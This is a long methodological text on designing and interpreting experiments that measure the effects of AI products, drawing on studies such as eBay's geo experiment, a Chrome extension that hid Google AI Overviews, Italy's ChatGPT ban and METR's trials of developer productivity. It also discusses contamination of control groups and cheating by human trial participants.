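In *Consumer Heterogeneity and Paid Search Effectiveness*, Blake, Nosko and Tadelis (2014) used a geo experiment to test whether eBay's ads on Google paid for themselves. For 60 days in 2012, eBay turned off its ads in 68 of the 210 American regions for all search terms that didn't include its name. The assignment was only partly random, because the researchers drew a random set of candidate regions and then used an algorithm to divide them into two groups with similar past sales.

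The ads increased sales by an estimated 0.66%, which was not statistically significant. eBay lost about 63 cents on every dollar it spent on them (95% confidence interval, 3 cents to $1.24). An ordinary regression of sales on ad spending, with controls for date and region, had suggested a profit of more than $14 per dollar. The ads brought in new customers and increased purchases by people who rarely used eBay, but most of the money went to clicks by frequent shoppers who would have bought anyway. The estimate covers only short-term sales, so it leaves out anything the new customers bought later.

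The separation between regions was imperfect. In regions without ads, sales that eBay's records credited to a recent ad click fell by about 72%, when they should have fallen to zero. Google sometimes misjudged where a person was, and eBay located customers by shipping address, which is wrong for people who shop while traveling. Such errors make the regions' treatments more alike and push the estimated effect toward zero, although a correction based on actual spending also found almost no effect.

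Auctions created interference between regions. People from regions with and without ads could bid on the same item, so an ad that attracted a bidder in one region could raise what a winner in another region paid. This would make the ads' effect look smaller than it was. Blake and colleagues therefore analyzed only fixed-price sales, though they report that including auctions made little difference.

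### Varying the share treated

Treating everyone in some towns and nobody in others gives the overall effect but doesn't show who gained and who lost. Hudgens and Halloran's *Toward Causal Inference With Interference* (2008) analyzes a two-stage design that does. The researcher first randomly assigns each town a share of people to treat, then randomly chooses which people in the town to treat. The table applies this design to the job seekers, with some towns at 0% and others at 50%.

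| Comparison | What it identifies | Result in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Treated and untreated people in the 50% towns | Direct effect: what the tool does for one person when half the town has it | 50% − 30% = +20 points |
| Untreated people in the 50% towns and people in the 0% towns | Indirect effect: what other people's use does to somebody without the tool | 30% − 40% = −10 points |
| Treated people in the 50% towns and people in the 0% towns | Total effect on a treated person | 50% − 40% = +10 points |
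| Everyone in the 50% towns and everyone in the 0% towns | Overall effect on the town | 40% − 40% = 0 |

The total effect is the sum of the direct and indirect effects, but it covers only the people who were treated. They are 10 points better off than if the tool had never reached their town, while the town as a whole gains nothing. Adding towns at 100% would show what happens when everyone has the tool, which the 50% towns can't show because displacement may change as use spreads.

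*Do Labor Market Policies Have Displacement Effects?* (Crépon, Duflo and colleagues, 2012) uses this design to evaluate a French program that paid private agencies to help unemployed young graduates find work. Each of 235 areas was assigned a share of eligible job seekers (0, 25, 50, 75 or 100%) to receive the offer. After eight months, people with the offer were 2.5 percentage points more likely to have a stable job than people without it in the same areas. But people without the offer in those areas were 2.1 points less likely to have a stable job than people in areas with no program. Most of the apparent gain therefore came from displacement, and a standard trial within each area would have greatly overstated the program's benefit. According to the research network J-PAL, even the advantage over people without the offer in the same areas had disappeared after 12 months.

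The evidence for displacement is weaker than this summary makes it sound. The 2.1-point loss was significant only at the 10% level. If counseling displaces other job seekers, the loss should grow as a larger share of job seekers receives it, but Crépon and colleagues could not detect this, possibly because they had too few areas at each share. The strongest support for displacement is that losses were larger where eligible graduates competed mainly with one another. J-PAL reports a loss of 7.7 points in very competitive job markets. The researchers may also have missed some of the harm, because they had no data on displaced workers who were ineligible for the program.

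Only about 35% of the people offered counseling enrolled, which complicates estimating the complier effect because those who ignored the offer still had to compete with those who accepted it. To estimate counseling's effect on participants compared with having no program in the area, the researchers had to assume that displacement affects both groups equally, as they state in their 2012 slides.

Researchers rarely run two-stage trials, according to *Defining and Estimating Outcomes Directly Averted by a Vaccination Program* (2025). One reason is cost, since each share of people treated has to be tested in enough areas. An AI developer could run one more cheaply than a health ministry or an employment agency, because it can turn a feature on for 25% of accounts in one region and 75% in another with a few lines of code. A tool that writes job applications would be an obvious candidate for such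 a trial.

### Whether borders can contain AI

Developers already release some products in one country before another, so they have the software to restrict access by region. But countries are few and differ in many ways, and within a country the developer has to infer where people are. Some users will hide their location with a virtual private network (VPN), which routes their traffic through another place. The developer could prevent some of the errors that affected eBay by assigning accounts by billing address, or by where a person logged in most often before the test. If 92% of users in treatment regions and 7% in control regions still end up with memory, the analyst can divide the ITT by the difference, 0.85. That correction assumes people who get around the restriction don't affect their neighbors.

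Randomizing by region is harder when people work remotely, because a team may edit the same document from five regions. A test of an AI assistant's effect on the team's work should therefore randomize teams or firms. But firms compete with each other. If an assistant helps one architecture practice win contracts from another, a trial that randomizes practices will count both the treated group's gain and the control group's loss as a benefit of the AI, just as the test of job seekers did. Randomizing whole cities would capture this competition if the practices work locally, but not if they bid for projects across the country.

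The test itself can also connect regions that otherwise have little contact. Chen and Au point out that when an advertiser has a fixed budget, the ad platform may spend more in one region at the expense of another. Similarly, if a chat service has limited computing capacity, switching memory off in half the country might free up servers and make answers faster in the other half. The company would then mistakenly attribute the benefit of the faster answers to memory.

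For some outcomes, even a whole country is too small a unit to contain the effects of AI. Programmers everywhere can download code that an AI wrote in one region, along with its security flaws. AI-written articles enter search results worldwide, and a person applying for a remote job competes with applicants from many countries. National bans and outages occasionally cut off a whole country's access to AI, but its residents still read those articles and compete with those applicants.

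### When no region is untreated

A geo experiment measures the difference between regions, so it misses any effect that all of them share. Suppose AI use in the treatment regions leads national employers to cut junior hiring by 3% everywhere and by an additional 1% in those regions. The experiment would detect only the additional 1%. If general-purpose AI changes wages, prices or hiring throughout an economy, no region shows what would have happened without AI.

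Economists have therefore compared occupations, and three 2026 studies of young workers show how hard the results are to interpret. *No Widespread Displacement*, by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, found that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. *Generative AI*, from the Banque de France, found that permanent hiring of young people in France had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, but it found no discernible fall in total headcount. Head Topics reported in *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* that Statistics Canada had found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring, and that youth hiring had also fallen in jobs with little exposure.

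The studies may disagree partly because they measure different things. Hiring can fall while headcount stays level if fewer people leave their jobs. The studies also cover different countries, where employers may have adopted AI at different speeds.

Comparing occupations has the same weakness as comparing job seekers in one town. If exposed occupations and other occupations each employ 100,000 young people, and AI causes 5,000 to move from the first group to the second, employment in exposed occupations will be 9.5% below employment in the others (95,000 against 105,000), even though all 200,000 still have jobs. The comparison can also understate the harm from AI. Young people who can't find work as programmers may compete for jobs in shops and displace other young applicants, so hiring of those applicants falls in an occupation that AI barely affects. The Canadian decline in less exposed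 jobs could reflect this displacement or a weak economy unrelated to AI, and we can't tell which from the size of the gap between occupations.

Developers could have produced better evidence by choosing at random which regions got capable chatbots first. It is too late to do that for chatbots in general, but a developer could still do it for a new capability that no competitor offers, such as an agent that does a junior employee's whole job. The developer could record hiring in each region before extending access to the rest. Even then, the test would measure only the difference between the change in hiring in the early regions and the change in the others.

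## Experiments that outsiders can run without the developer

Most of the designs so far require someone who can switch the product off for a random group of people or regions. University researchers, journalists and regulators usually can't do that, so the table lists four other ways for them to get a comparison.

| Route | What it estimates | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Change the product on the user's own device | The effect of seeing a feature | Reaches only volunteers, and only what appears on their screens |
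| Encourage a random group to use the AI | The effect on people whom the encouragement persuaded | Nearly useless if the encouragement barely changes use |
| Pay a random group to stop using the AI | The effect of giving it up, for people willing to quit at that price | Quitting differs from never having started |
| Compare people before and after a ban, outage or staggered launch | The effect on people who lost access or got it early | Something else may have changed at the same time |

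### Hiding the feature in the user's browser

Google displays AI-written answers, called AI Overviews, above many of its search results. Publishers complain that people read these answers and never visit the websites they draw on. Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, tested this without Google's help, using a Chrome extension they wrote that could record and alter the pages the browser displayed.

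In January 2026 the researchers recruited Americans through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Participants had to use Chrome as their only browser and Google as their main search engine. The extension checked their last 20 days of browsing to exclude people who rarely went online or used their computers mainly for surveys. PPC Land reports that 3,710 people began the screening and 1,065 entered the experiment.

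Each participant was randomly assigned to one of three groups for two weeks. For 396 people, the extension recorded their searches and changed nothing. For 374, it deleted every overview and moved the other results up to fill the gap. It sent the remaining 295 to AI Mode, Google's conversational search page, whenever they searched.

The extension acted after Google had chosen the page's contents, so it could record which searches would have shown an overview. This was equivalent to ghost logging, but the researchers didn't need access to Google's servers. Google generated overviews at similar rates in both groups, for 43% of searches in the group that could see them and 41% in the group where the extension hid them.

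On these searches, people made an average of 0.37 clicks to outside websites with an overview and 0.62 without one, excluding ads. Overviews reduced these clicks by 39.8% (calculated before rounding) and raised the share of searches that ended without a visit to any outside website from 54% to 73%. These figures come from a June revision, whose main results Agarwal (2026) repeats in *The Impact of Google AI Overviews on Publisher Traffic and User Experience*. The April draft reported 0.38 and 0.61 clicks, a 38% reduction.

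The extension changed nothing on searches that had no overview to hide, so these searches served as a placebo check. If chance had put people who click more in the group whose overviews were hidden, that group would have clicked more on these searches too. In the April draft, that group made 0.66 clicks per search, compared with 0.63 in the control group, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

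An analyst without the experiment would have reached almost exactly the same result from the April figures. Within the control group, people made 40% fewer clicks on searches with an overview (0.38 per search) than on searches without one (0.63). The Pew Research Center made a comparison of this kind in 2025 and found that people clicked an ordinary result on 8% of visits with an AI summary and 15% without. Selection bias was small in the April data because the two kinds of search attract about the same number of clicks when neither has an overview, but nobody could have known that without hiding them.

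Comparing searches instead of people can mislead, because people may search for different things once their overviews disappear. Agarwal and Sen also counted each person's clicks over the whole two weeks. People who stayed for the full period averaged about 16 clicks from searches that triggered overviews when the overviews were shown, 32% fewer than the 23.5 when the extension hid them. Across all searches, most of which never trigger an overview, the April draft reports 0.52 clicks per search with overviews shown and 0.64 with them hidden. This 19% reduction is closer to what publishers as a whole would notice.

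### Whether users lost anything

After two weeks, people without overviews and people in the control group gave nearly identical ratings for their satisfaction with Google, the quality of its information and the ease of finding it. More than 95% of people in both groups had noticed no change or weren't sure. Agarwal and Sen conclude that overviews reduce visits to publishers without measurably improving search.

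The satisfaction questions may have missed a small benefit. In an interview for Seufert's podcast *Quantifying the impact of AI Overviews on outbound clicks*, Agarwal said that overviews might make each search slightly more convenient, but that people might forget this by the end of two weeks. The questions did detect a larger difference in the AI Mode group, whose members rated their satisfaction 1.14 points lower than the control group did.

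The AI Mode result is less reliable than the rest, and the researchers treat it as exploratory. Many people in that group uninstalled the extension or installed another one that forced Google to show plain web results. Those who remained made 0.36 clicks per search, compared with 0.53 in the control group, but they were probably the people who minded AI Mode least.

Google's published objections are to earlier studies. It told PPC Land that Pew's study had "a flawed methodology and skewed queryset", and its head of search wrote, according to Digiday, that outside studies "inaccurately suggest dramatic declines in aggregate traffic". In November 2026, Radsch, a critic of Google, predicted in *No Cure Without Evidence?* that the company would dispute this newer study.

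Google argues that the remaining clicks are more valuable. Engadget's *Google: Actually, AI in Search is driving more queries and higher quality clicks* quotes it as saying that people who click after reading an AI answer want to explore further. If overviews removed mostly worthless visits, the remaining visits would be longer on average. The revised paper found no meaningful difference in time spent on the page, how often people went back to the results, or how often they left within ten seconds.

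Google also argues that AI makes people search more, which could offset the loss per search. The experiment provides weaker evidence against this claim. People without overviews made about 5 fewer searches than the control group's average of 98, but the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 22 fewer to 12 more. A two-week test also can't show whether overviews have gradually led people to bring more questions to Google.

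After the two weeks, the researchers swapped the two main groups. Sen told Seufert that about 60% of participants kept the extension, and that hiding overviews increased clicks again. The participants were paid volunteers at desktop computers, and phone users may behave differently. An extension can only change what the browser displays. It could hide a chatbot's suggestions or add a warning above its answers, but it couldn't replace the model or test a phone app.

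Publishers can experiment by withdrawing their sites from Google's AI features. Southern (2026), in *Google's AI Features Sent One Site An Estimated 21% Of Its Clicks*, reports on a site that did so and saw a possible rise in clicks on its regular listings. Schwartz (2026), in *Google AI Overviews & AI Mode 0.9% Click-Through Rate*, describes a small study in which opting out was followed by a fall in regular clicks. With so few sites, ordinary fluctuations could explain either result. Overviews still appear with other sites' material after a site opts out, so these tests estimate what a site gains from being included but can't show what it would gain if overviews disappeared.

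### Encouraging people to use AI

An encouragement design randomizes an inducement, such as a free subscription or a training course, and lets people decide whether to use the AI. Researchers can buy the subscriptions themselves, so they don't need the developer's permission. The trials that randomized Microsoft 365 Copilot licenses worked in much the same way, because workers could ignore the license.

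Suppose a university wants to know whether a chatbot improves exam results. It gives a free subscription to 1,000 of 2,000 students, chosen at random. During the term, 70% of the students offered the subscription and 40% of the others use the chatbot. Exam scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, and students offered the subscription score 1.5 points higher on average, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.6 to 2.4. Dividing by the 30-percentage-point difference in use gives a complier effect of 5 points, with an interval from about 2 to 8.

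Now suppose most students who want a chatbot already have one, so the offer raises use only from 40% to 45%. If the effect on those it persuades is still 5 points, the expected difference between the groups is 0.05 × 5 = 0.25 points. The interval around the complier effect would run from about −12 to 22. The working formula for sample size becomes:

n per group ≈ 16σ²/(difference in use × complier effect)²

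The strong inducement requires about 710 students per group and the weak one about 25,600, because a difference in use one-sixth as large requires a sample 36 times as large.

Even that interval understates the uncertainty, because the difference in use is itself an estimate. With 1,000 students per group, a true difference of 5 points could easily appear as 1 point or 9. If it appeared as 1 point, the same quarter-point difference in scores would give an estimated effect of 25 points. Economists call an inducement with this problem a weak instrument. They check for it by dividing the difference in use by its standard error and squaring the result. An old rule of thumb is that this figure should be at least 10, and many economists now want much more. It is about 200 for the strong inducement and about 5 for the weak one.

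The Anderson–Rubin method gives a valid interval even when the inducement is weak. The analyst tries one possible effect after another, subtracts it from the scores of everybody who used the chatbot, and keeps each value for which the two randomized groups don't differ significantly. With a weak inducement, the interval may be enormous or have no limit at all, in which case the university knows that its trial couldn't answer the question.

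A weak inducement also magnifies the error from any effect the inducement has on its own. If the subscription comes with a study-skills video that raises everyone's score by 0.2 points, the estimated complier effect is 0.7 points too high when use rises by 30 percentage points, but 4 points too high when use rises by 5. Recruiting more students wouldn't reduce this error.

Free subscriptions have another problem. Many people already use free chatbots, so the offer may turn few non-users into users but move many existing users to a better model. If the better model improves their scores, the formula counts that gain as an effect on the few new users. The university should define the treatment as using the paid version, or choose only students who don't already use a chatbot. Training courses raise a similar problem because they change how people use AI as well as whether they use it.

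Researchers can't prove that an inducement affects outcomes only by changing how much people use the AI, but they can look for signs of other effects. For example, if some students take an exam on a subject the chatbot can't help with, the inducement shouldn't change their scores on that exam.

Some studies replace the random inducement with a characteristic that predicts use. In *The Household Impact of Generative AI*, Blank, Schubert and Zhang (2026) used American households' browsing before ChatGPT existed to predict which of them would adopt it. They estimate that adoption substantially increased leisure browsing and left time on productive digital tasks unchanged. Without randomization, they must assume that households with different browsing habits would have changed their leisure browsing in the same way without ChatGPT. They can check whether the households were already diverging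 before its release, but they still need the assumption for the period afterward.

### Paying people to stop

When nearly everyone already uses a product, persuading people to give it up may be easier than finding people who have never tried it. The model for this approach is *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), by Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues. They asked American Facebook users how much money they would need to deactivate their accounts for the four weeks before the 2018 midterm elections. They then randomly selected some of those who would accept less than $102 and paid them $102 each to deactivate.

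Deactivation freed about an hour a day. People spent more time with friends and family, knew less about the news and held less polarized political views. Their self-reported well-being rose by 0.09 standard deviations. Detecting an effect of that size takes about 2,000 people per group by the working formula, so paying the treatment group alone would cost roughly $200,000.

Researchers could run the same trial with chatbots. They would ask each person for the lowest payment they would accept to quit and randomly choose who gets an offer. Then, among people willing to quit for the amount offered, they would compare those who got the offer with those who didn't. Checking that people had quit would be harder. A deactivated Facebook profile disappears from public view, but researchers wouldn't know if someone opened a chatbot on another device. People could also switch to a rival chatbot or read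 the AI answers in their search results, so the researchers would have to decide whether quitting means giving up one product or all of them.

The result applies only to people whose price the researchers can afford. Somebody who relies on a chatbot for work, or feels close to it, may ask for thousands of dollars and be left out of the comparison. Researchers can check whether the effect grows with the price people named. If it does, the effect is probably larger still for people who asked for too much.

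Stopping AI use is also a different treatment from never starting. Suppose a programmer needed 60 minutes for a task before using AI, needs 40 minutes with it, and would now need 70 without it because of lost practice. An abstention trial would show that the AI saves 30 minutes, but the programmer saves only 20 compared with never having adopted it. The other 10 minutes are due to lost practice, yet they would be included in the trial's estimate of the AI's benefit. A longer trial would show whether this difference shrinks as people regain the skill.

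Participants know they have quit and may guess what the researchers expect to find. The payment could also cheer them up. A later trial, run with Meta's cooperation around the 2020 election, reduced the payment problem by paying both groups to leave Facebook, the control group for one week and the treatment group for six. Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues report in *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (2025) that the longer break improved a measure of happiness, depression and anxiety by 0.06 standard deviations.

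### Bans and outages

Sometimes a government or a technical fault withdraws AI from people for reasons that have little to do with them. Researchers call this a natural experiment. They usually analyze it with a method called difference-in-differences:

effect = (change in the affected group) − (change in the comparison group)

Subtracting one group's change from the other's removes any lasting difference between the groups and any change that both experience. Because assignment isn't random, researchers must assume parallel trends, meaning that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the event. They can check whether the groups moved together before the event, but they can't observe what would have happened afterward without it.

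At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and the company blocked ChatGPT there for about four weeks. Kreitmeir and Raschky's *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023) used data on more than 8,000 programmers on the code-sharing site GitHub to compare Italy with other European countries. Italians' output fell by around 50% in the first two business days and then recovered. Searches for tools to bypass internet blocks rose at the same time.

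The researchers attribute the drop in programmers' output during Italy's ChatGPT ban to disruptions such as setting up a VPN, so it doesn't show that ChatGPT had doubled their output. They later studied more than 36,000 GitHub users in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024) and found that less experienced Italians briefly produced more and better code during the ban, while experienced ones became less productive at routine tasks. Researchers can therefore reach quite different conclusions from the same ban, depending on whose work they measure and how.

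Small differences between countries matter when a ban lasts only a few weeks. Good Friday, which fell a week after the ban began, is a working day in Italy but a public holiday in Germany. A comparison that ignored the holiday would make Italians look more productive without ChatGPT. Researchers can test for such problems by pretending that the ban happened in an earlier month or in another country. If these placebo bans often show effects as large as the real ban's, the result is probably noise.

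Outages are shorter but more frequent, so researchers can average over many of them. This assumes that their timing is unrelated to how much people would otherwise have achieved. The assumption fails if servers crash when demand is highest, because those are also the busiest working hours. Comparing each outage with the same hour in other weeks helps, as does checking that users of an unaffected rival product show no change.

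Outages mostly show how people cope with a surprise. If programmers finish 10 fewer tasks than usual during a two-hour outage and 10 extra that evening, the outage only delayed their work, but an analyst who looks only at those two hours will mistake the delay for lost output. Even a full day without a chatbot can't show what people would do if they had time to hire an assistant or learn a skill.

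### Staggered launches

The petition website Change.org gave users in the United States, Britain and Canada an AI tool for drafting petitions 11 weeks before it reached Australia. *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (Corpus, Gilbert and colleagues, 2026) used the delay to estimate the tool's effect.

The tool lengthened the median petition, originally 110 words, by about 54 words and made petitions more alike. Independent raters judged petitions written with access to the tool better written and more persuasive. But the share that received a comment within 30 days changed by −2.5 percentage points (95% confidence interval −6.4 to 1.3). This doesn't establish that the tool did harm, but it makes an improvement of more than about 1.3 points unlikely.

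These are effects of having access, like an intention-to-treat estimate. The researchers estimate that slightly more than half of the petitions written with access were AI-generated. Because they used the launch dates, they also didn't have to judge which individual petitions were written by AI, which detection software does unreliably.

The main comparison relies on a single control country, Australia, which held a national referendum on October 14, 2023, less than two weeks into the period. The referendum could have changed what people petitioned about and how many others responded. Corpus and colleagues checked their result with a synthetic control that added New Zealand and India, but New Zealand held a general election on the same day as the referendum. A brief rise in political interest is unlikely to explain the whole result, because the share of petitions with a comment was lower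 in most of the 11 weeks. The groups had also followed similar trends before the launch, and people who wrote petitions both before and after it showed the same pattern.

### AI Overviews and Wikipedia

Google's overviews also reached some countries before others. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan (2026), in *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic*, compared search-engine traffic to English Wikipedia articles with traffic to their German and French versions. After overviews became a default in American search in May 2024, English traffic fell by 5.45% relative to German and 4.82% relative to French. The researchers estimated the loss at about 100 million visits a month.

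This is compatible with the 39.8% reduction in the browser experiment, because a large effect on the affected searches can produce a small effect on a website's total traffic. Many readers of English Wikipedia live outside the United States, and most searches don't show an overview. To use invented shares, if 40% of the visits came from the United States and 30% of those came from searches that would now show an overview, a 40% drop in visits from those searches would reduce total traffic by 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.4, or 4.8%.

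Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan tested the parallel-trends assumption and found no significant drift between the languages before May 2024, and no significant effect when they analyzed the data as if overviews had launched that March. They also calculated how far the trends could diverge after the launch before the decline stopped being significant. The limit was 40% of the largest pre-launch change for German and 35% for French. This margin is fairly thin, because a divergence as large as one that had already occurred would make the result inconclusive. The pre-launch period was also only five months long.

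Using Japanese as the comparison gave a decline of 16.5%, three times as large. The researchers trust this estimate less because the Japanese edition has a different audience and the comparison covers a shorter period. All three comparisons show a decline, but its size depends heavily on the language chosen. All three could also be biased if English speakers were taking more of their questions to ChatGPT over the same months than German, French or Japanese speakers were. The estimates would then include visits lost to ChatGPT in the effect of Google's overviews.

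## When the control group stops being a control group

Every experiment described so far needs some people to go without the AI, and these people are becoming harder to find. METR, a research nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, began two similar trials of AI coding tools in 2025. In the second, so many developers avoided working without AI that METR considered its estimates unreliable.

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports the first trial, which ran from February to June 2025. The researchers paid 16 developers $150 an hour to work on large open-source projects that the developers had contributed to for five years on average. Each developer listed real tasks, such as fixing bugs, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then determined whether the developer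 could use AI on that task.

Across 246 tasks, allowing AI increased completion time by 19% (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%). Before the trial, the developers forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterward they still believed it had cut their time by 20%. The result applies to experts who were working on code they knew well and using early-2025 tools, mostly Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

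METR (2026) started the second trial in August 2025 with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. They worked on more than 800 tasks across 143 code repositories, and many now used agents such as Claude Code and Codex. With AI allowed, tasks took the returning developers 18% less time (interval from 38% less to 9% more) and the new developers 4% less (15% less to 9% more).

Both intervals include zero. But if we treat the two trials as independent, chance would produce a shift as large as that from +19% to −18% only about 2% of the time. Most of the problems in the second trial probably made AI look less useful than it was. So the evidence that AI had begun to help these developers more is stronger than the evidence about how much it helped.

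### Which way each problem biased the result

| Problem in the second trial | Likely effect on the estimated time saving |
|---|---|
| Developers who expected the most from AI declined to take part | Too small for developers as a whole |
| 30% to 50% of developers withheld some tasks that they did not want to do without AI | Too small for their work as a whole |
| METR cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour | Too small, if the keenest AI users were the first to decline |
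| Some developers left tasks unfinished when they could not use AI | Too small, if they abandoned the longest tasks |
| Developers did other work while their agents ran | Too small if they counted the waiting time, too large if they forgot time spent supervising |
| The quality of the finished work differed with and without AI | Could be either |
| Developers chose tasks that suited agents | Larger than the gain in the value of their work |

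Developers who refused to take part or withheld tasks did so before random assignment. The submitted tasks were still divided at random, but they were no longer typical. Suppose a developer has 100 tasks that would each take an hour without AI. AI saves 5% of the time on 60 of them and 50% on the other 40, for an overall saving of 23%. If the developer withholds half of those 40, the trial will measure a saving of about 16%. If the developer withholds all 40, it will measure 5%. The true effect for new developers could therefore be much larger than the 4% estimate, although METR notes that the selection seems to have affected only a minority of developers and tasks.

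Unfinished tasks can bias the comparison because developers abandon them after learning whether they may use AI. If developers drop the long tasks assigned to be done without AI and finish the short ones, AI will look slow by comparison. One developer completed none of the tasks assigned by coin toss to be done without AI.

The pay cut makes the refusals harder to interpret. Based on interviews and surveys, METR attributes them mainly to developers' higher expectations of AI. After the first trial, one developer had already said he was unlikely to join another because he didn't want to give up AI on half of his work. But the pay fell at the same time as the tools improved, so the rise in refusals doesn't measure how much more useful AI had become.

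Agents also made time harder to record. If an agent works on a task for an hour while the developer spends 45 minutes on something else, the task takes 15 minutes of the developer's time, but someone who notes only its start and end times will record 60 minutes.

Even a perfect record of time can exaggerate AI's benefit, because people change which tasks they do when AI makes some of them faster. METR's *Task Substitution and Uplift* (2026) describes a hypothetical engineer who spends four hours a day writing four documents and four hours writing four pull requests (proposed changes to code). AI halves the time a pull request takes, so the engineer now writes eight. The engineer is 33% more productive on the old day's work, which would take six hours with AI instead of eight, but 50% more productive on the new day's work, which would have taken 12 hours without AI.

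The gain in value lies between those two figures if the engineer divides the day sensibly. The extra pull requests are worth something, but not enough for the engineer to have written them when each one took longer. If AI instead cuts the time for a pull request from five hours to one, the two figures are 67% and 200%, so the choice of tasks can matter more than any measurement error.

### What METR has tried since

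METR proposed six ways forward. Three would keep a human control group:

- **Shorter, more intensive trials, possibly with higher pay.** More people might then agree to work without AI and keep to the rules.
- **Fixed tasks.** Developers could not withhold tasks that the researchers had chosen, but METR had let them choose their own to make the trial realistic.
- **Assigning whole developers to work with or without AI.** This also reduces the withholding of tasks. However, METR expects more developers to refuse, and the trial would detect less with the same number of people.

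The other three are better questionnaires, tests of what agents can do by themselves, and observational data on how developers use AI. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) gives automated analysis of agent transcripts as an example of its alternative approaches.

Higher pay addresses the refusals most directly, but it gets more expensive as AI improves. One developer told METR that he avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without. At $150 an hour, observing such a task costs $300 with AI and $3,000 without it.

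METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers. The median respondent said AI had tripled their speed and made their work between 1.4 and 2 times as valuable, depending on how METR phrased the question about value. METR doubts the size of these gains. Its own staff reported the smallest gains of any group it examined, perhaps because they knew about the first trial. METR also looked closely at seven people who claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more measures. It could inspect public work by two, and was confident that both had exaggerated. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, so the sample may overrepresent enthusiasts.

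Output data have a similar weakness. Anthropic reported that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. From this, Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, inferred in July that coding agents had more than doubled the output of Anthropic's researchers. The inference assumes that a line of code is worth as much as before, and others at METR disagree with it. The research organization Epoch AI used AI judges to estimate how long engineers would have needed to write observed code without AI. It acknowledges that this gives only an upper bound on the time saved, since engineers without AI would have built less or built something else.

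The median survey respondent said they would give up 29% of a month's salary to keep AI for that month. In the survey report, METR suggests repeating the question and actually removing some respondents' access for a month. That would give people a reason to answer carefully, and it would also be an abstention trial like the one that paid people to leave Facebook.

### When the control group uses another AI

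Becker and colleagues could check recordings of developers' screens, but a company usually can't see what people in its holdout do elsewhere. People who don't have access to its chatbot may use a competitor's. With this contamination, the test measures the product's advantage over its rivals instead of the effect of using AI.

Suppose a company withholds its writing assistant from half of a group of office workers. The assistant and its rivals each raise the quality of a worker's reports by 10 points, and 90% of the treatment group uses the company's assistant. The table shows what happens as more of the control group uses a rival product.

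| Control group using a rival | ITT | Workers who use AI only because of the assignment | People needed, compared with no contamination |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 9 points | 90% | Same |
| 30% | 6 points | 60% | 2.25 times as many |
| 60% | 3 points | 30% | 9 times as many |
| 85% | 0.5 points | 5% | 324 times as many |

With 60% contamination, dividing the ITT by the difference between the groups in the use of any AI (0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3) correctly gives a complier effect of 10 points. But this effect applies only to the 30% of workers who would use the company's assistant if they had it and wouldn't look for a replacement if they didn't. They are probably less enthusiastic about AI than the 60% who would look for a replacement.

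Dividing the ITT by the difference in use of the company's own product (0.9 − 0 = 0.9) gives 3.3 points instead. That is the product's average advantage over what its users would otherwise have used, which for two thirds of them is an equally good rival. If the company's assistant had an effect of 12 points and its rivals 10, the ITT would be 4.8, and dividing by 0.3 would give 16 points, more than the effect of either product.

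Economists met this problem in evaluations of Head Start, the American preschool program for disadvantaged children. Many children who don't get a place can attend another public or private preschool. Kline and Walters (2015), in *Evaluating Public Programs with Close Substitutes*, found that Head Start had larger effects on children who would not otherwise have attended preschool. They distinguish the effect of offering a place, the effect relative to a child's next best alternative, and the effect relative to no program.

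A company can reasonably use the comparison with the next best alternative to decide whether to keep its assistant, but that comparison is misleading as evidence that AI is harmless. If held-out users of a companion chatbot move to a rival that makes them equally dependent, the company will find that its product causes no additional dependence. Each of its competitors could find the same, even if companion chatbots together caused a lot of dependence.

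Contamination also makes it easier to pass a non-inferiority test, because it usually moves the estimated harm toward zero. A developer that reports a reassuring result should therefore report how many people in the control group used a competing product.

### Cheating and expectations

The 16 researchers whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed in July and August 2025 had struggled with many of these problems. Their trials ranged from fewer than 20 to nearly 5,000 participants, with a median of 110. One researcher expected more cheating than in a drug trial, because anyone with internet access can find a chatbot, while people who don't receive an experimental drug probably can't get it elsewhere.

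The researchers suggested giving the control group restricted laptops, blocking AI websites on the network, or scheduling the groups at different times so that they don't share answers. They also suggested monitoring AI use, or offering an amnesty at the end so that participants can admit to cheating without losing their payment or facing any other penalty. Bonuses for good work need care because they imitate real motivation but also give the control group a reason to cheat.

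These controls suit a short laboratory task better than months of ordinary work. A trial in a classroom or office gives more realistic results, but people there talk to each other and can use AI on their own phones. The developer is also more likely to change the model during a longer trial.

Removing people in the control group who break the rules, as some researchers have proposed, can make the bias worse. Suppose 20% of participants would use AI despite a ban, and these people score 10 points higher than the others with or without it. Removing them lowers the control group's average by 2 points. The treatment group contains the same kind of people, but they all stay because AI is allowed there. The AI then appears to add 2 points even if it has no effect. It is safer to keep the rule-breakers in the intention-to-treat (ITT) analysis and use the AI use they report to calculate the complier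 effect.

Participants' expectations are harder to control because people know whether they are talking to a chatbot, whereas a patient can take a placebo without knowing it. Those who have a chatbot may try harder because they expect it to help, and those who don't may resent being without one and give up early. Several developers in METR's first trial said taking part had sometimes led them to overuse AI. METR found no clear difference between how much AI slowed them and how much it slowed developers who said they had used it normally.

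Paskov and colleagues suggest hiding from graders which group produced the work. This prevents the graders' expectations from affecting the scores, but participants' expectations can still affect their work. Whether that effect is a bias depends on the question. An employer who buys an assistant also gets its users' enthusiasm, though this may fade. A researcher who wants to measure the model's own contribution has to exclude that enthusiasm. When a trial compares two versions of the same chatbot, the researchers can often avoid the problem by not telling participants which version they have.

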